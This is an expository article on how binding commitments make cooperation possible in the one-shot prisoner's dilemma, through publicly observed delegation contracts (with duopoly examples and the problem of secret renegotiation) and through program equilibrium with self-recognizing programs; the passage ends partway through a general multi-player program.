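# Cooperation through enforced delegation contracts and through programs that read each other

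## The cooperation problem and two ways of binding a player

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. Its most famous example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and in early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The story about prison sentences came from Albert Tucker. He wanted to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

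Cooperation seems impossible when two people play the game only once. Economists and computer scientists have found two ways to make it possible, both of which let each player bind himself beforehand in a way the other can see. He can sign a public contract that pays somebody else to play for him, or submit a computer program that reads the other player's program before choosing an action.

### The game and its payoffs

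*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives a small example of the cooperation problem. Two programmers each have some private disk space and must decide whether to open it to the public. Both are better off if both open their space than if neither does, but each would most like to keep his own closed while the other opens his. Opening the space counts as cooperating, and keeping it closed counts as defecting. In the table below, the two players are Row and Column, and each cell lists Row's payoff first.

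| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs already include everything the players care about, such as kindness and guilt, so decency gives them no further reason to cooperate.

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns her one point more whatever he does, so game theorists call it a dominant choice. Column faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Promising beforehand to cooperate doesn't change this, because each player still gains a point by breaking the promise.

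Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. A player who switches from mutual defection to cooperation lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is unstable because either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting.

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, because both players would be better off with 3 each. The other three outcomes are Pareto optimal. These include the two in which one player gets 4 and the other gets 0, since any other outcome would leave the player with 4 worse off. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't rule out one player exploiting the other.

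In games that unfold in steps, a Nash equilibrium can include plans that no player would want to carry out. Suppose Row moves first and Column sees her move before he makes his. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines backward induction as solving such a game from the last move back to the first. If Row has cooperated, Column gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so he defects. Row foresees this and defects too. Now suppose Column plans to defect if Row defects, but to cooperate one time in four if she cooperates. Row can expect only 0.75 from cooperating, so she defects and gets 1. Neither player gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If Row did cooperate, Column's plan would give him an average of 3.75, less than the 4 he would get by always defecting. The plan is part of an equilibrium only because Row never cooperates, so Column never has to carry out that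 part of it.

The New World Encyclopedia's *Game theory* credits Reinhard Selten with introducing the stricter test, subgame perfect equilibrium, in 1965. In such an equilibrium, each player's plan is their best from every point of the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. In the game where Row moves first, the only such equilibrium is for both players to defect at every point. The test suits contracts because people sign them first and act on them later, and a pay contract is of little use if the person being paid would rather do something else when it is time to act.

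### The worst a player must accept

A player's minimax payoff, which Tennenholtz calls her threat point, is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she responds as well as possible. Suppose Column cooperates with probability p. Row's best response is to defect, which earns her 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p on average. Column minimizes this by always defecting (p = 0), so Row's minimax payoff is 1.

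A payoff is individually rational if it is at least as high as the player's minimax payoff, which here is 1. Mutual defection gives each player exactly 1. When one player gets 4 and the other gets 0, the 0 is not individually rational, because the player who gets it could have guaranteed herself 1 by defecting.

These two ideas lead to the folk theorems, so called because they circulated among game theorists before anyone published them. A folk theorem is a result that every feasible, individually rational payoff, or some stated subset of these, can arise in equilibrium. A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it through some mixture of the game's outcomes. The classic case is a game that the same players repeat forever. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) describes the theorem as the fact that such games have many different equilibrium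 outcomes.

Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. With the payoffs above, a player who defects first gains 1 once, by getting 4 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later round, by getting 1 instead of 3. If each round has the same chance of being followed by another, and that chance is at least one in three, she gains nothing on average by defecting.

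Such a theorem covers many payoffs besides those of mutual cooperation. Row can get at most 3⅔ while Column still receives his minimax payoff of 1. This happens when both cooperate a third of the time and Row defects while Column cooperates the rest of the time. The theorem covers this outcome, as well as 1 each, 3 each and everything in between. A folk theorem therefore shows which payoffs players could sustain, but does not imply that they will settle on 3 each.

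Players who play a game only once cannot punish anyone in later rounds. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) argues that they do not need repetition if they have a rich enough set of ways to commit themselves in advance.

### Schelling on binding oneself

The idea that a player can gain by giving up freedom of choice goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. He wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he recalled that he had the idea as a graduate student and then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

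His example is a house worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher won't convince the seller, who knows he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The bet helps the buyer because it makes every price above $16,000 worse for him, leaving the seller to choose between accepting $16,000 and keeping the house.

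The bet works only if the buyer cannot cancel it and the seller knows this. Schelling pointed out that the seller could find the third party and offer him a modest sum to release the buyer, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party would collect nothing. This kind of contract moves the negotiation to the third party, so its strength depends on how hard he is to reach or tempt.

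Schelling also saw that an agent can make a buyer's position more convincing, because the agent may carry instructions that nobody can change in time or have interests of his own. In an out-of-court settlement, a motorist's insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than he can, because it has a reputation to protect in all its later cases.

The devices described so far help a player get a larger share at the other side's expense. Schelling treated promises separately, as commitments to the person one is dealing with, and illustrated them with the corporation's legal "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. One of the small games in his essay has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, and he concludes that if the players must move simultaneously, both must be able to make enforceable promises.

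### Why the commitment must respond to the other side

An unconditional promise to cooperate does not solve the problem, even if it is enforceable. Suppose Row irrevocably commits to cooperating. Column then gets 3 if he cooperates and 4 if he defects, so he defects and Row gets 0.

If both players bound themselves in this way, each would get 3, but neither has a reason to do it. If the opponent has promised, a player gets 3 by promising too and 4 by staying free to defect. If the opponent has not promised, she gets 0 by promising and 1 by staying free. The decision whether to promise is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma.

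A commitment helps when it depends on what the other player does. Suppose Row again moves first, but Column has publicly bound himself to cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. Row now gets 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so she cooperates.

When both players move at once, a rule of this kind can be circular. Kalai and colleagues consider two players who each commit to matching the other's action. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit those commitments, which don't determine which one occurs. If one player commits to matching and the other to mismatching, no pair of actions fits. Similarly, if two shops each advertise a price $50 below any competitor's, no pair of prices fits both advertisements.

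Their solution is to make a commitment depend on the other player's commitment, which already exists, instead of on the action that commitment will produce. They illustrate this with a divorce. Husband and wife can each hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one, and the lawyers know each other's type. A tough lawyer is aggressive towards everyone. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else, including a spouse without a lawyer. With the payoffs from the table, if the husband has hired a flexible lawyer, the wife gets 3 by hiring one too. She gets 1 if she hires a tough lawyer or is aggressive in person, and 0 if she comes without a lawyer and cooperates. Hiring two flexible lawyers is therefore an equilibrium, even though each spouse remains free to come without one.

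Once the two flexible lawyers have met, either client would gain by secretly telling their lawyer to attack, since that would bring 4 instead of 3. The example leaves out this possibility, and the model assumes that the lawyers always act according to their type. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their devices are mathematical constructs, and they leave to others the question of which ones could exist in real life.

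### A paid delegate or a program that reads

A player with a stake in the outcome, called the principal, can commit to cooperating by appointing a delegate, such as a lawyer, and paying him to cooperate. Their delegation contract sets the delegate's pay as a function of what happens in the base game, which is the game whose outcome matters to the principals (here, the prisoner's dilemma). If the delegate earns more by cooperating, he will cooperate even when his principal would rather he did not. The contract must be observable, meaning that the other side knows its terms before the delegates act. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy) adds that the pay scheme must be irreversible to work as a commitment. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) showed that when everyone knows the contracts, any Pareto optimal outcome can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

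The other method relies on code instead of a delegate's motives. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as text and then outputs an action in the base game. Tennenholtz builds on von Neumann's point from the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare with other text. Since both texts exist before either program acts, a program can respond to the other player's commitment without the circularity of a rule that depends on the other player's action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player gains by submitting a different one, and Tennenholtz showed that the one-shot prisoner's dilemma has such an equilibrium in which both players cooperate. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to an earlier article that Howard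 published in 1988.

### Four questions to ask of any such arrangement

These contracts and programs range from pay agreements that a court upholds to software that other software can read. Four questions help compare them.

- Who enforces the commitment? An enforcer is whatever makes a commitment hold after a party would rather break it. The house buyer needed a third party whom the seller could not buy off. Programs need something too: Tennenholtz remarks that the computer that runs them is not necessarily the authority that carries out the actions they select.
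- What can the commitment condition on? It might be the other player's action, the final outcome, the terms of the other side's contract or the text of a program. The thing one cares about is often out of sight. Schelling's example is the bribed voter in a secret ballot, whom the briber may have to pay according to who wins, since he cannot find out how the man voted.
- Does the wording matter? Two contracts can require the same conduct in different words, and two programs can behave identically although one has an extra blank line. An arrangement is syntactically robust if it treats such pairs alike.
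- What must the players be able to see? It could be the whole of a program, the pay clause of a contract or only the type of lawyer across the table, and they must see it early enough to respond. Kalai and colleagues assume that each device knows which device it faces, and they leave partly visible commitments as an open problem.

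## Publicly observed pay contracts for delegates

The simplest of these arrangements is the public pay contract, which needs no software. Polo and Tedeschi, in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games* (1997), set out the order of events:

1. Each principal offers her delegate a contract, which fixes his pay for every combination of the two delegates' actions. If a delegate refuses, the game ends.
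2. Both contracts become public.
3. Each delegate chooses an action. He knows both contracts, but not what the other delegate is choosing.
4. The actions become visible to everyone, including a court.
5. Each principal pays what her contract requires.

Everyone knows everyone else's preferences from the start. A delegate accepts a contract only if he expects to earn at least as much as he could elsewhere. Since the principal makes the only offer, she offers him exactly what he could earn elsewhere. He cares about his pay and perhaps about the actions themselves, but has no loyalty to his principal.

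### Paying a delegate to match the other side

Suppose Row and Column, the two programmers with disk space to share, each hire a delegate. Each contract pays the delegate 0.2, in the same units as the game's payoffs, if the two delegates take the same action, and nothing otherwise. A delegate who expects the other to cooperate earns 0.2 by cooperating and nothing by defecting. If both expect cooperation, both cooperate, and each programmer gets 3, or 2.8 after the fee.

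Row cannot do better by paying her delegate to defect. Column's delegate reads her contract, and since his own contract pays him for matching, he defects too. Row then gets 1 instead of 3. She would get 4 only if he still cooperated. If she pays her delegate to cooperate unconditionally, Column's delegate cooperates too and she gets 3, as before. So no contract that leads her delegate to a definite action gives her more than 3 before the fee. The fee can be anything below 2, because a principal who defected in person would get 1 and pay no fee.

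Random choices complicate this, because Row could pay her delegate to mismatch, giving him ten cents if he alone cooperates and one cent if he alone defects. Column's delegate still wants to match, so no pair of definite actions suits both delegates. If they can randomize, their only equilibrium has Row's delegate cooperating half the time and Column's cooperating ten times in eleven. Row then gets about 3.2 on average, so she would prefer this contract to a matching one.

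Column can protect himself by paying his delegate the same for either action if Row's delegate cooperates, but only for defecting if Row's delegate defects. Any chance that Row's delegate will defect then makes Column's delegate prefer to defect. But if Row's delegate is certain to cooperate, Column's delegate earns the same from either action, so cooperation depends on what he chooses when indifferent. Polo and Tedeschi's model leaves out this difficulty because each delegate picks a definite action.

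Even without random choices, the matching contracts have a weakness. The delegates' pay looks like this, with Row's delegate first:

| | Column's delegate cooperates | Column's delegate defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row's delegate cooperates | 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0 |
| Row's delegate defects | 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Public contracts make cooperation possible but do not guarantee it. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium between the delegates, and they earn as much from it as from mutual cooperation, so the contracts give them no reason to prefer either. If Row expected both delegates to defect, she would do better to pay hers simply to cooperate, because Column's delegate would then cooperate too. But if she did that, Column would want to switch to paying for defection and get 4. Both principals paying for defection from the start is also an equilibrium, since neither gains by changing contracts alone.

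### The claim of a unique equilibrium

In the abstract of *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman and colleagues make the stronger claim that the equilibrium can be unique. They demonstrate this with two competing firms.

Merzoni (2008), in *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, describes the contracts behind the paper's result as target schemes. A delegate's pay depends on his principal's payoff, but it stops increasing once she gets the payoff she would have when the two principals' joint payoff is highest. In the prisoner's dilemma that payoff is 3, so Row's delegate would earn nothing extra by getting her 4.

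Flat pay removes the delegate's motive to exploit the other side but doesn't give him a motive to cooperate. If Column's delegate cooperates, Row's delegate earns the same whether he cooperates or defects. Flat pay alone therefore can't make mutual cooperation the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and the claim of uniqueness must depend on another condition.

Merzoni has another objection to the flat pay. He argues that the result would not hold under moral hazard, where a principal can't check his delegate's effort, because a target contract pays the same for a wide range of actions.

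Later descriptions of the result are also more modest than the abstract. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier version of the commitment folk theorem by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, cites it as an example of "partial folk theorems". Ehud Kalai is an author of both that paper and the one it cites.

### Choosing from the rival delegate's replies

Polo and Tedeschi give a general method for finding what a principal can achieve. A delegate's contract determines his reply function, which gives his best action for each action the other delegate might take. They prove that in equilibrium each principal gets the outcome she likes best among those on the *rival* delegate's reply function, after allowing for what she must pay her own delegate. Economists call a player in this position a Stackelberg leader, after the model in which one firm chooses its output first and the other responds.

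A principal can get her own delegate to do whatever she wants. If Row prefers some point on the rival's reply function to the present outcome, she can keep her existing contract but add a slightly higher payment for the one action that leads to that point. Her delegate then takes that action, and the rival's delegate, who has seen the new term, replies as his own contract leads him to. Row is therefore limited only by the rival's reply function and the wage her delegate could earn elsewhere.

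In the prisoner's dilemma, the reply function of a delegate with a matching contract has two points, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so Row chooses between a payoff of 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

The delegation game is odd because both principals are leaders at once. In an ordinary leader's game, one firm moves first and the other follows. Here, neither principal sees the other's contract before offering her own, but each chooses hers as if the rival's delegate were going to follow.

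### Two firms and their managers

Most of this theory was developed to study companies whose owners hire managers. In *Managerial delegation theory revisited*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini trace it to papers from the second half of the 1980s by Vickers, by Fershtman and Judd, and by Sklivas. The standard example is a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms sell the same product, each decides how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises.

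Suppose the price is 80 when the firms produce nothing and falls by 1 for every unit they make. Each unit costs 20, so the price starts 60 above cost. If the firms produce q1 and q2, firm 1's profit is (60 − q1 − q2) × q1.

If the owners choose output themselves, firm 1's best reply to q2 is 30 − q2/2. Firm 2's best reply is symmetric, so in equilibrium each firm produces 20 units. The price is then 20 above cost and each firm earns 400. If each produced 15 instead, the price would be 30 above cost and each would earn 450. But if firm 2 produced 15, firm 1 would do best to produce 22.5 and earn about 506. The owners face a problem much like the prisoner's dilemma, although here their cooperation would harm their customers.

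Now each owner hires a manager and pays him according to a mixture of the firm's revenue and its costs, as in Fershtman and Judd (1987) and Sklivas (1987). If the contract counts only part of the cost, the manager is more aggressive, because each unit looks cheaper to him than it is. His reply function moves up but keeps its slope of −1/2, so he still cuts output by half a unit for every extra unit the rival makes.

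Suppose firm 2's manager responds to firm 1's quantity, q1, by producing K − q1/2, where K depends on how much of the cost his contract counts. Firm 1's owner, choosing as a leader, earns (60 − K − q1/2) × q1, which is highest when q1 = 60 − K. If both firms produce the same quantity q, then q = K − q/2, so K = 1.5q. Substituting this into q = 60 − K gives q = 24. This matches Polo and Tedeschi's general formula, which is two-fifths of the gap between the starting price and cost, divided by the slope of demand.

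When calculating the manager's pay, each owner counts only 8 of the 20 that a unit costs. The price is 12 above the full unit cost, and each firm earns 288.

| | Output per firm | Price above cost | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners choose output themselves | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Managers paid on their own revenue and cost | 24 | 12 | 288 |
| Highest joint profit | 15 | 30 | 450 |

Both owners would be better off without these managers, but neither gains by dropping the contract alone. If firm 1's owner went back to paying her manager on true profit, he would produce 16, the rival would produce 28, and her profit would fall from 288 to 256. An owner whose rival could not use such a contract would gain from using one. Her firm would produce 30, the rival would cut back to 15, and she would earn 450 to the rival's 225. Merzoni concludes more generally that a player always gains from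 being the only one able to delegate strategically, but that both may lose when both delegate and each side's best response to an increase in the other's action is to reduce its own.

The direction of the distortion depends on how firms compete. Fershtman and Judd (1984), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, found that when firms sell differentiated goods and compete on price, owners give managers less than the full marginal profit. Uncertainty about costs reduces the distortion.

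### Rewarding managers for relative performance

Owners can't reach 450 with contracts based only on their own firm's revenue and cost, because these contracts let an owner shift her manager's reply function up or down but not change its slope. Polo and Tedeschi add a term that gives weight g to the rival's profit, which makes the slope −(1 + g)/2. By setting g and the charge for costs together, the owner can choose the function's height and slope.

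When each firm produces 15 units, one more unit from firm 1 adds 30 to its profit from that sale and takes away 15 by lowering the price of its other units, for a net gain of 15. Each extra unit from firm 2 lowers firm 1's profit by 15. As the leader, firm 1's owner will therefore stay at 15 units only if firm 2's manager matches each small increase, so the manager's reply function needs a slope of +1. That requires g = −3, which means the contract deducts $3 from the manager's pay for each $1 of the rival's profit.

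Punishing a manager for his rival's profit helps the two firms cooperate. It gives him a reason to drive the price down if the rival expands, so a rival owner who can read his contract leaves output unchanged.

For the reply function to pass through 15 units each, the contract must also charge the manager 80 per unit, four times the true cost. Apart from terms he can't affect, his pay then simplifies to −(q1 − q2)², the negative of the squared difference between the two outputs. He does best by producing what the rival produces, so the bonus is equivalent to a matching contract. An owner whose rival uses this contract earns (60 − 2q) × q from any output q she induces. Her profit is highest at 15 units, where she earns 450.

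But both reply functions are now q1 = q2, so the managers are in equilibrium at any equal outputs, such as 15 units each or 20 each, just as the delegates in the prisoner's dilemma could match each other by defecting. Changing the weight doesn't help, because each reply function needs a slope of +1 at 15 units each, and two straight lines with that slope through the same point are the same line.

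A curved rule can avoid this problem. Suppose each contract pays the manager to produce as close as possible to q + (15 − q)³/10,000, where q is the rival's output. If the rival makes 5 units, he aims for 5.1, and if the rival makes 25, he aims for 24.9. The correction is so small near 15 that the owners' incentives there don't change, but the only equilibrium between the managers is now 15 each. The owners still have to settle on these contracts instead of others that would also be in equilibrium.

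### How many outcomes the contracts allow

Polo and Tedeschi prove a folk theorem. If principals can use any contract that depends on the two actions, every individually rational outcome can arise in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Fershtman and colleagues had covered only Pareto optimal outcomes. They had also assumed that a delegate's preference for money is separate from his preferences over the actions, an assumption Polo and Tedeschi drop.

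The proof starts from the desired outcome and works backwards to a contract. At that outcome, the contract must give the delegate his required pay, make the chosen action his best one, and give his reply function a slope that leaves the rival principal no reason to deviate. These conditions restrict the contract only near that outcome, so a flexible enough formula can meet them for almost any outcome, and many different formulas can support the same one.

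Some of these outcomes are bad for both owners. In the duopoly, a firm can hold its rival to zero profit by flooding the market, so outputs of 29 each are individually rational even though each firm earns only 58. Contracts that put a weight of about 0.86 on the rival's profit can sustain these outputs.

Polo and Tedeschi call this multiplicity "endemic". They attribute the single equilibrium in Fershtman and Judd's model and in Sklivas's to strong limits on the contracts owners may write. In the example, those limits leave each owner with 288, less than if nobody had hired a manager. If owners can write richer contracts, they can earn 450 each, but they can also end up with less than 288.

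### What the court has to do

The theory assumes that a court can establish what both delegates did, including the one who works for the other side, because a matching contract is useless otherwise. Polo and Tedeschi concede that people rarely write contracts on both delegates' actions. They regard their contracts as shorthand for realistic ones, since pay that depends on revenues, costs and rivals' profits depends indirectly on the actions. That works when everyone knows the demand and the costs. They add that the assumption would be much harder to justify if some people knew more than others.

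The court must also make the principal pay. Once the delegates have acted, a principal has nothing more to gain from her delegate and would rather keep the money, so a delegate who foresees this has no reason to match anybody.

A court with these powers could also enforce simpler deals, which raises the question of why the players need delegates. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) let players publicly offer each other payments that depend on what they do, and assume that a court can see the actions and enforce the offers. They find that the result is not always efficient, even with full information and no contracting costs. Each player designs offers to steer the others to her own advantage, which can lead to inefficient outcomes even in a game whose original equilibria were efficient. They point out that in a delegation game, a player can change only her own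 side's incentives and can't pay the rival to behave differently. They consider this difference critical, and it leads to completely different results.

A court might also decline to enforce such a contract. Merzoni says that an open commitment to cooperate would be rather unrealistic for firms in an oligopoly, where cooperation means raising prices together.

### Secret changes to the contract

The strongest reason to doubt these contracts is that the two people who signed one can agree to change it. Row would like her delegate to defect while Column's cooperates. After the contracts become public, she can privately offer her delegate a little more than 0.2 to defect. This replaces the 0.2 she would have paid him for matching, so it costs her almost nothing extra, and she gets 4 instead of 3.

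Column's delegate anticipates this. Since he expects Row's delegate to defect, his own contract leads him to defect too, and both principals end up with 1, just as they would without the public contracts. To prevent this, a court would have to hold two people to an agreement that both want to abandon, which Merzoni calls a strong requirement in many settings.

Michael Katz formalized the objection in 1991. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, summarize his result that if the other side can't see the contracts, the Nash equilibrium outcomes are the same as without delegates. Polo and Tedeschi report that he concluded the same about contracts that the parties can secretly renegotiate.

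Gerratana and Koçkesen show the problem in a small bargaining game. The first player proposes how to divide three units, either two for himself and one for the second player or the reverse. The second player accepts or refuses, and if she refuses, both get nothing. Without a delegate, she would accept even one unit, so the first player keeps two.

The second player can do better by hiring an agent whose contract pays him only if he refuses the bad proposal or accepts the good one. The first player reads the contract and offers her two units. But if the first player made the bad proposal anyway, she and her agent would both gain by cancelling the contract, accepting one unit and sharing it. If they are free to cancel, the first player knows that they will, and he makes the bad proposal.

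The commitment can survive if the second player can't see the proposal. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's version, the second player's agent keeps her share of the division and owes her 2 units if he accepts but only 0.5 if he refuses. He would lose 1 by accepting the bad proposal and 0.5 by refusing it, so he refuses. He accepts the good one because it lets him break even. If he asks to owe less after a bad proposal, she suspects that he received the good one and is trying to keep part of it, so she turns him down. The first player therefore makes the good proposal, even though the second player and her agent are legally free to change the contract.

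This protection isn't dependable. In a second game with very similar payoffs, the agent can offer her a fixed sum that is more than she could expect from the old contract, whatever the first player has done. She accepts, so the commitment no longer holds.

### Making secret changes expensive

Polo and Tedeschi answer the objection differently. They assume that a secret payment costs the principal more than an official one of the same size, because hiding it may require awkward bookkeeping, expensive finance, or favours in place of money. They prove that if the extra cost grows with the payment, every individually rational outcome can again arise, even if the extra cost is very small.

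Suppose that secret payments cost Row an extra 5%. When her delegate breaks the matching contract, she saves whatever he loses under it, so secretly compensating him costs her only the extra 5%. If he loses 0.2, the bribe costs her 0.01 on net, and she gains 1. But the public contract could also fine him 20 for failing to match. Row would then have to pay him 20.2 in secret, and the extra 5% would be 1.01, which is more than she gains. The delegate never pays the fine if all goes well, but he must be able to pay it. The fine also makes it costlier for the delegates to misjudge each other, since one who expects cooperation and meets defection now owes 20.

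In the duopoly, a manager under the squared-difference contract who produces 16 units against the rival's 15 loses only 1. If secret compensation carries a 5% surcharge, making up that loss costs the owner an extra 0.05, and her profit rises by 14. The contract needs a different shape, not just a larger penalty, because under this formula the manager's loss from a small enough departure is always tiny compared with the owner's gain.

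The contract therefore needs a kink, a point where the pay suddenly starts to fall steeply. Suppose that when the rival produces 15, the manager loses 300 for every unit he makes above 15. Undoing this penalty in secret costs the owner an extra 15 per unit, which is more than she can gain. Polo and Tedeschi show that without kinks, only isolated outcomes survive secret renegotiation. In models where managers care only about money, those are the outcomes the owners would reach without managers.

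If the cost of secrecy is instead fixed regardless of the bribe's size, it deters cheating only if it exceeds the whole gain from cheating, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Small fixed costs leave most outcomes unprotected, and Polo and Tedeschi's folk theorem no longer holds in general. They acknowledge that only evidence from particular cases could show which kind of cost is realistic. Their reply therefore works where the cost of hiding a payment rises in proportion to its size, but a principal who can secretly pay a delegate at no extra cost can still undo any of these contracts.

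Merzoni finds that letting the parties change their contracts may even help cooperation, if the changes become public before the managers choose their output. In his model, a manager's contract is worth his while only if both firms keep their output low. If the rival owner writes a more aggressive contract, that manager would be better off leaving, so he insists on a new contract, and both firms renegotiate. They end up with the aggressive contracts that each would otherwise have written. With the numbers above, and ignoring the cost of effort that Merzoni includes, an owner who tries to break away from cooperation ends up with 288 instead of 450.

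This depends on nobody changing the contracts again in private. Merzoni suggests that large companies come close to meeting this condition, since shareholders usually have to ratify a chief executive's contract, and that executives from the same social circle can monitor each other.

### Why the wording doesn't matter

Column's delegate responds to what he expects Row's delegate to do. Row's contract with her delegate affects him only by changing that expectation, so any two contracts that give her delegate the same reply function affect him in the same way.

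In the duopoly, one contract could pay the manager his revenue, minus four times his costs, minus three times the rival's profit. Another could just penalize him by the square of the difference between the two outputs. The contracts are worded very differently, but both managers would match the rival's output, so the rival owner would have no reason to treat them differently. The same would be true of two differently written objectives for a software delegate, so the arrangement is syntactically robust in this sense.

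The robustness comes from the contracts conditioning on actions and not on other contracts. Column's contract has no clause about Row's, so his delegate punishes Row for paying her delegate to defect only because he can work out what her delegate will do. *Observable Contracts as Commitments* (Katz, 2006) relaxes this restriction and lets contracts depend on one another.

To work that out, he must know both the text and what her delegate cares about besides money, since a bonus for matching won't persuade a delegate who hates cooperating more than he likes the bonus. He also has to know that the text is still in force, because a side letter between Row and her delegate can change what the delegate does without changing the public contract.

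## Programs that cooperate only with identical copies

Row and her delegate could undo their public contract with a private one. Tennenholtz's program game has no paid delegate, so Row has nobody to make a side deal with. A computer runs the programs that Row and Column submit. Each program can read the other's text but can't see which action the other selects.

### Writing a program instead of choosing an action

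The simplest programs output a fixed action. If players could submit only these, the program game would be the same as the prisoner's dilemma. But a program is also text that other programs can read, so a player can submit one that compares the other player's program text with its own.

A program in Tennenholtz's very small language can store an action in a variable, compare two things, branch with IF, THEN and ELSE, and select an action with the command DO. The names P1 and P2 stand for the full texts of the two players' programs. The two numbers given to DO are the probabilities of cooperating and defecting, so DO(1, 0) always cooperates, DO(0, 1) always defects, and DO(0.5, 0.5) picks one at random with equal probability.

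The language has no loops. A program runs from top to bottom, every branch must reach a DO, and comparing two finite texts always finishes, so every program halts with an action. Without this guarantee, the game might have no result. For example, two programs that each run the other to determine its action can run forever.

A player might still submit a file with a syntax error or a branch that never reaches a DO. Tennenholtz gives that player a payoff worse than any in the base game and gives everyone else a payoff better than any in the base game, so nobody has a reason to submit such a file. For richer languages, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) offers a milder rule, under which a program that never halts counts as choosing a default action, such as defecting.

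### The identical-text program

The program that makes cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma is three lines long:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1, 0);
ELSE DO(0, 1);
STOP;
```

The program cooperates if the two texts are the same and defects otherwise. Since it refers to P1 and P2, not to "mine" and "yours", Row and Column can submit the same file. If they do, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3.

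Suppose Row submits any other text while Column keeps this one. The texts differ, so Column's program defects. Row then gets 1 if her program defects, 0 if it cooperates and something in between if it randomizes, so she has no reason to switch. The same is true of Column, so the pair of identical programs is a program equilibrium.

The proof doesn't depend on what Row's new program does. Even if it carefully analyzed Column's file, Column's program would still defect. Choosing randomly could help Row against a matching contract, but not here, because Column's program doesn't try to predict her action.

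Unlike two matching contracts, two copies of this program allow only one outcome, mutual cooperation. The players can still end up defecting, because they choose their programs separately. If both submit a program that always defects, neither can get more than 1 by changing it, so this is a program equilibrium too. But a player who submitted the identical-text program against an opponent whose program always defects would also get 1, and so would lose nothing by trying to cooperate.

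### Earlier versions of the program

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried to make sense of an argument Anatol Rapoport made in 1966. Rapoport argued that if Row and Column are equally rational and face the same choice, they will decide alike, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. They will either both cooperate or both defect, so each should cooperate. Howard called the argument unusual and wanted to examine it without getting into free will and backwards causation.

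His solution was to replace the people with programs. He borrowed the economist Ken Binmore's idea of players who wear a complete description of themselves on their foreheads. Row then doesn't have to assume that Column thinks as she does, because her program can check. Binmore himself thought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma irrational, according to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014).

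Howard's program had to recognize its own copies without a built-in way to refer to its own text. It couldn't store a complete copy of itself for comparison, because a text that contained itself and anything more would be longer than itself. So Howard wrote a set of instructions and put a copy of them in quotation marks at the end. The program checks that the other text begins with the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks, so only an exact copy passes.

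He also wrote this as a working program in BASIC, a simple programming language. Its 37 lines are eighteen instructions, eighteen lines of data that repeat them, and an END statement.

Howard imagined a tournament with five copies of this program and five programs that always defect, in which each program plays every other once. In his version of the game, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A program that always defects gets 1 from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A self-recognizing program gets 2 from each game against the four other copies and 1 from each game against the five defectors, for a total of 13. In a population of self-recognizing programs, a small group of invaders would get only 1 from almost every game and would eventually die out.

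Just before the article went to print, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee had independently found the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) credits the idea of submitting programs instead of actions to McAfee, Howard and a 1998 work by Ariel Rubinstein. Tennenholtz's main addition was a folk theorem for games with any number of players.

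### A program for any agreed outcome

The identical-text program always has the same reward, mutual cooperation, and the same punishment, defection. Tennenholtz's general program lets the players fill in both. They first agree on an outcome, and write into the program what each player should do to bring it about. They also write in what each player should do to hold any one of the others to that player's minimax payoff. The program then does the following:

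1. It goes through the other players in order and compares each one's text with its own.
2. If it finds a text that differs, it plays its part in punishing that player and stops.
3. If all the texts match, it plays its part in the agreed outcome.

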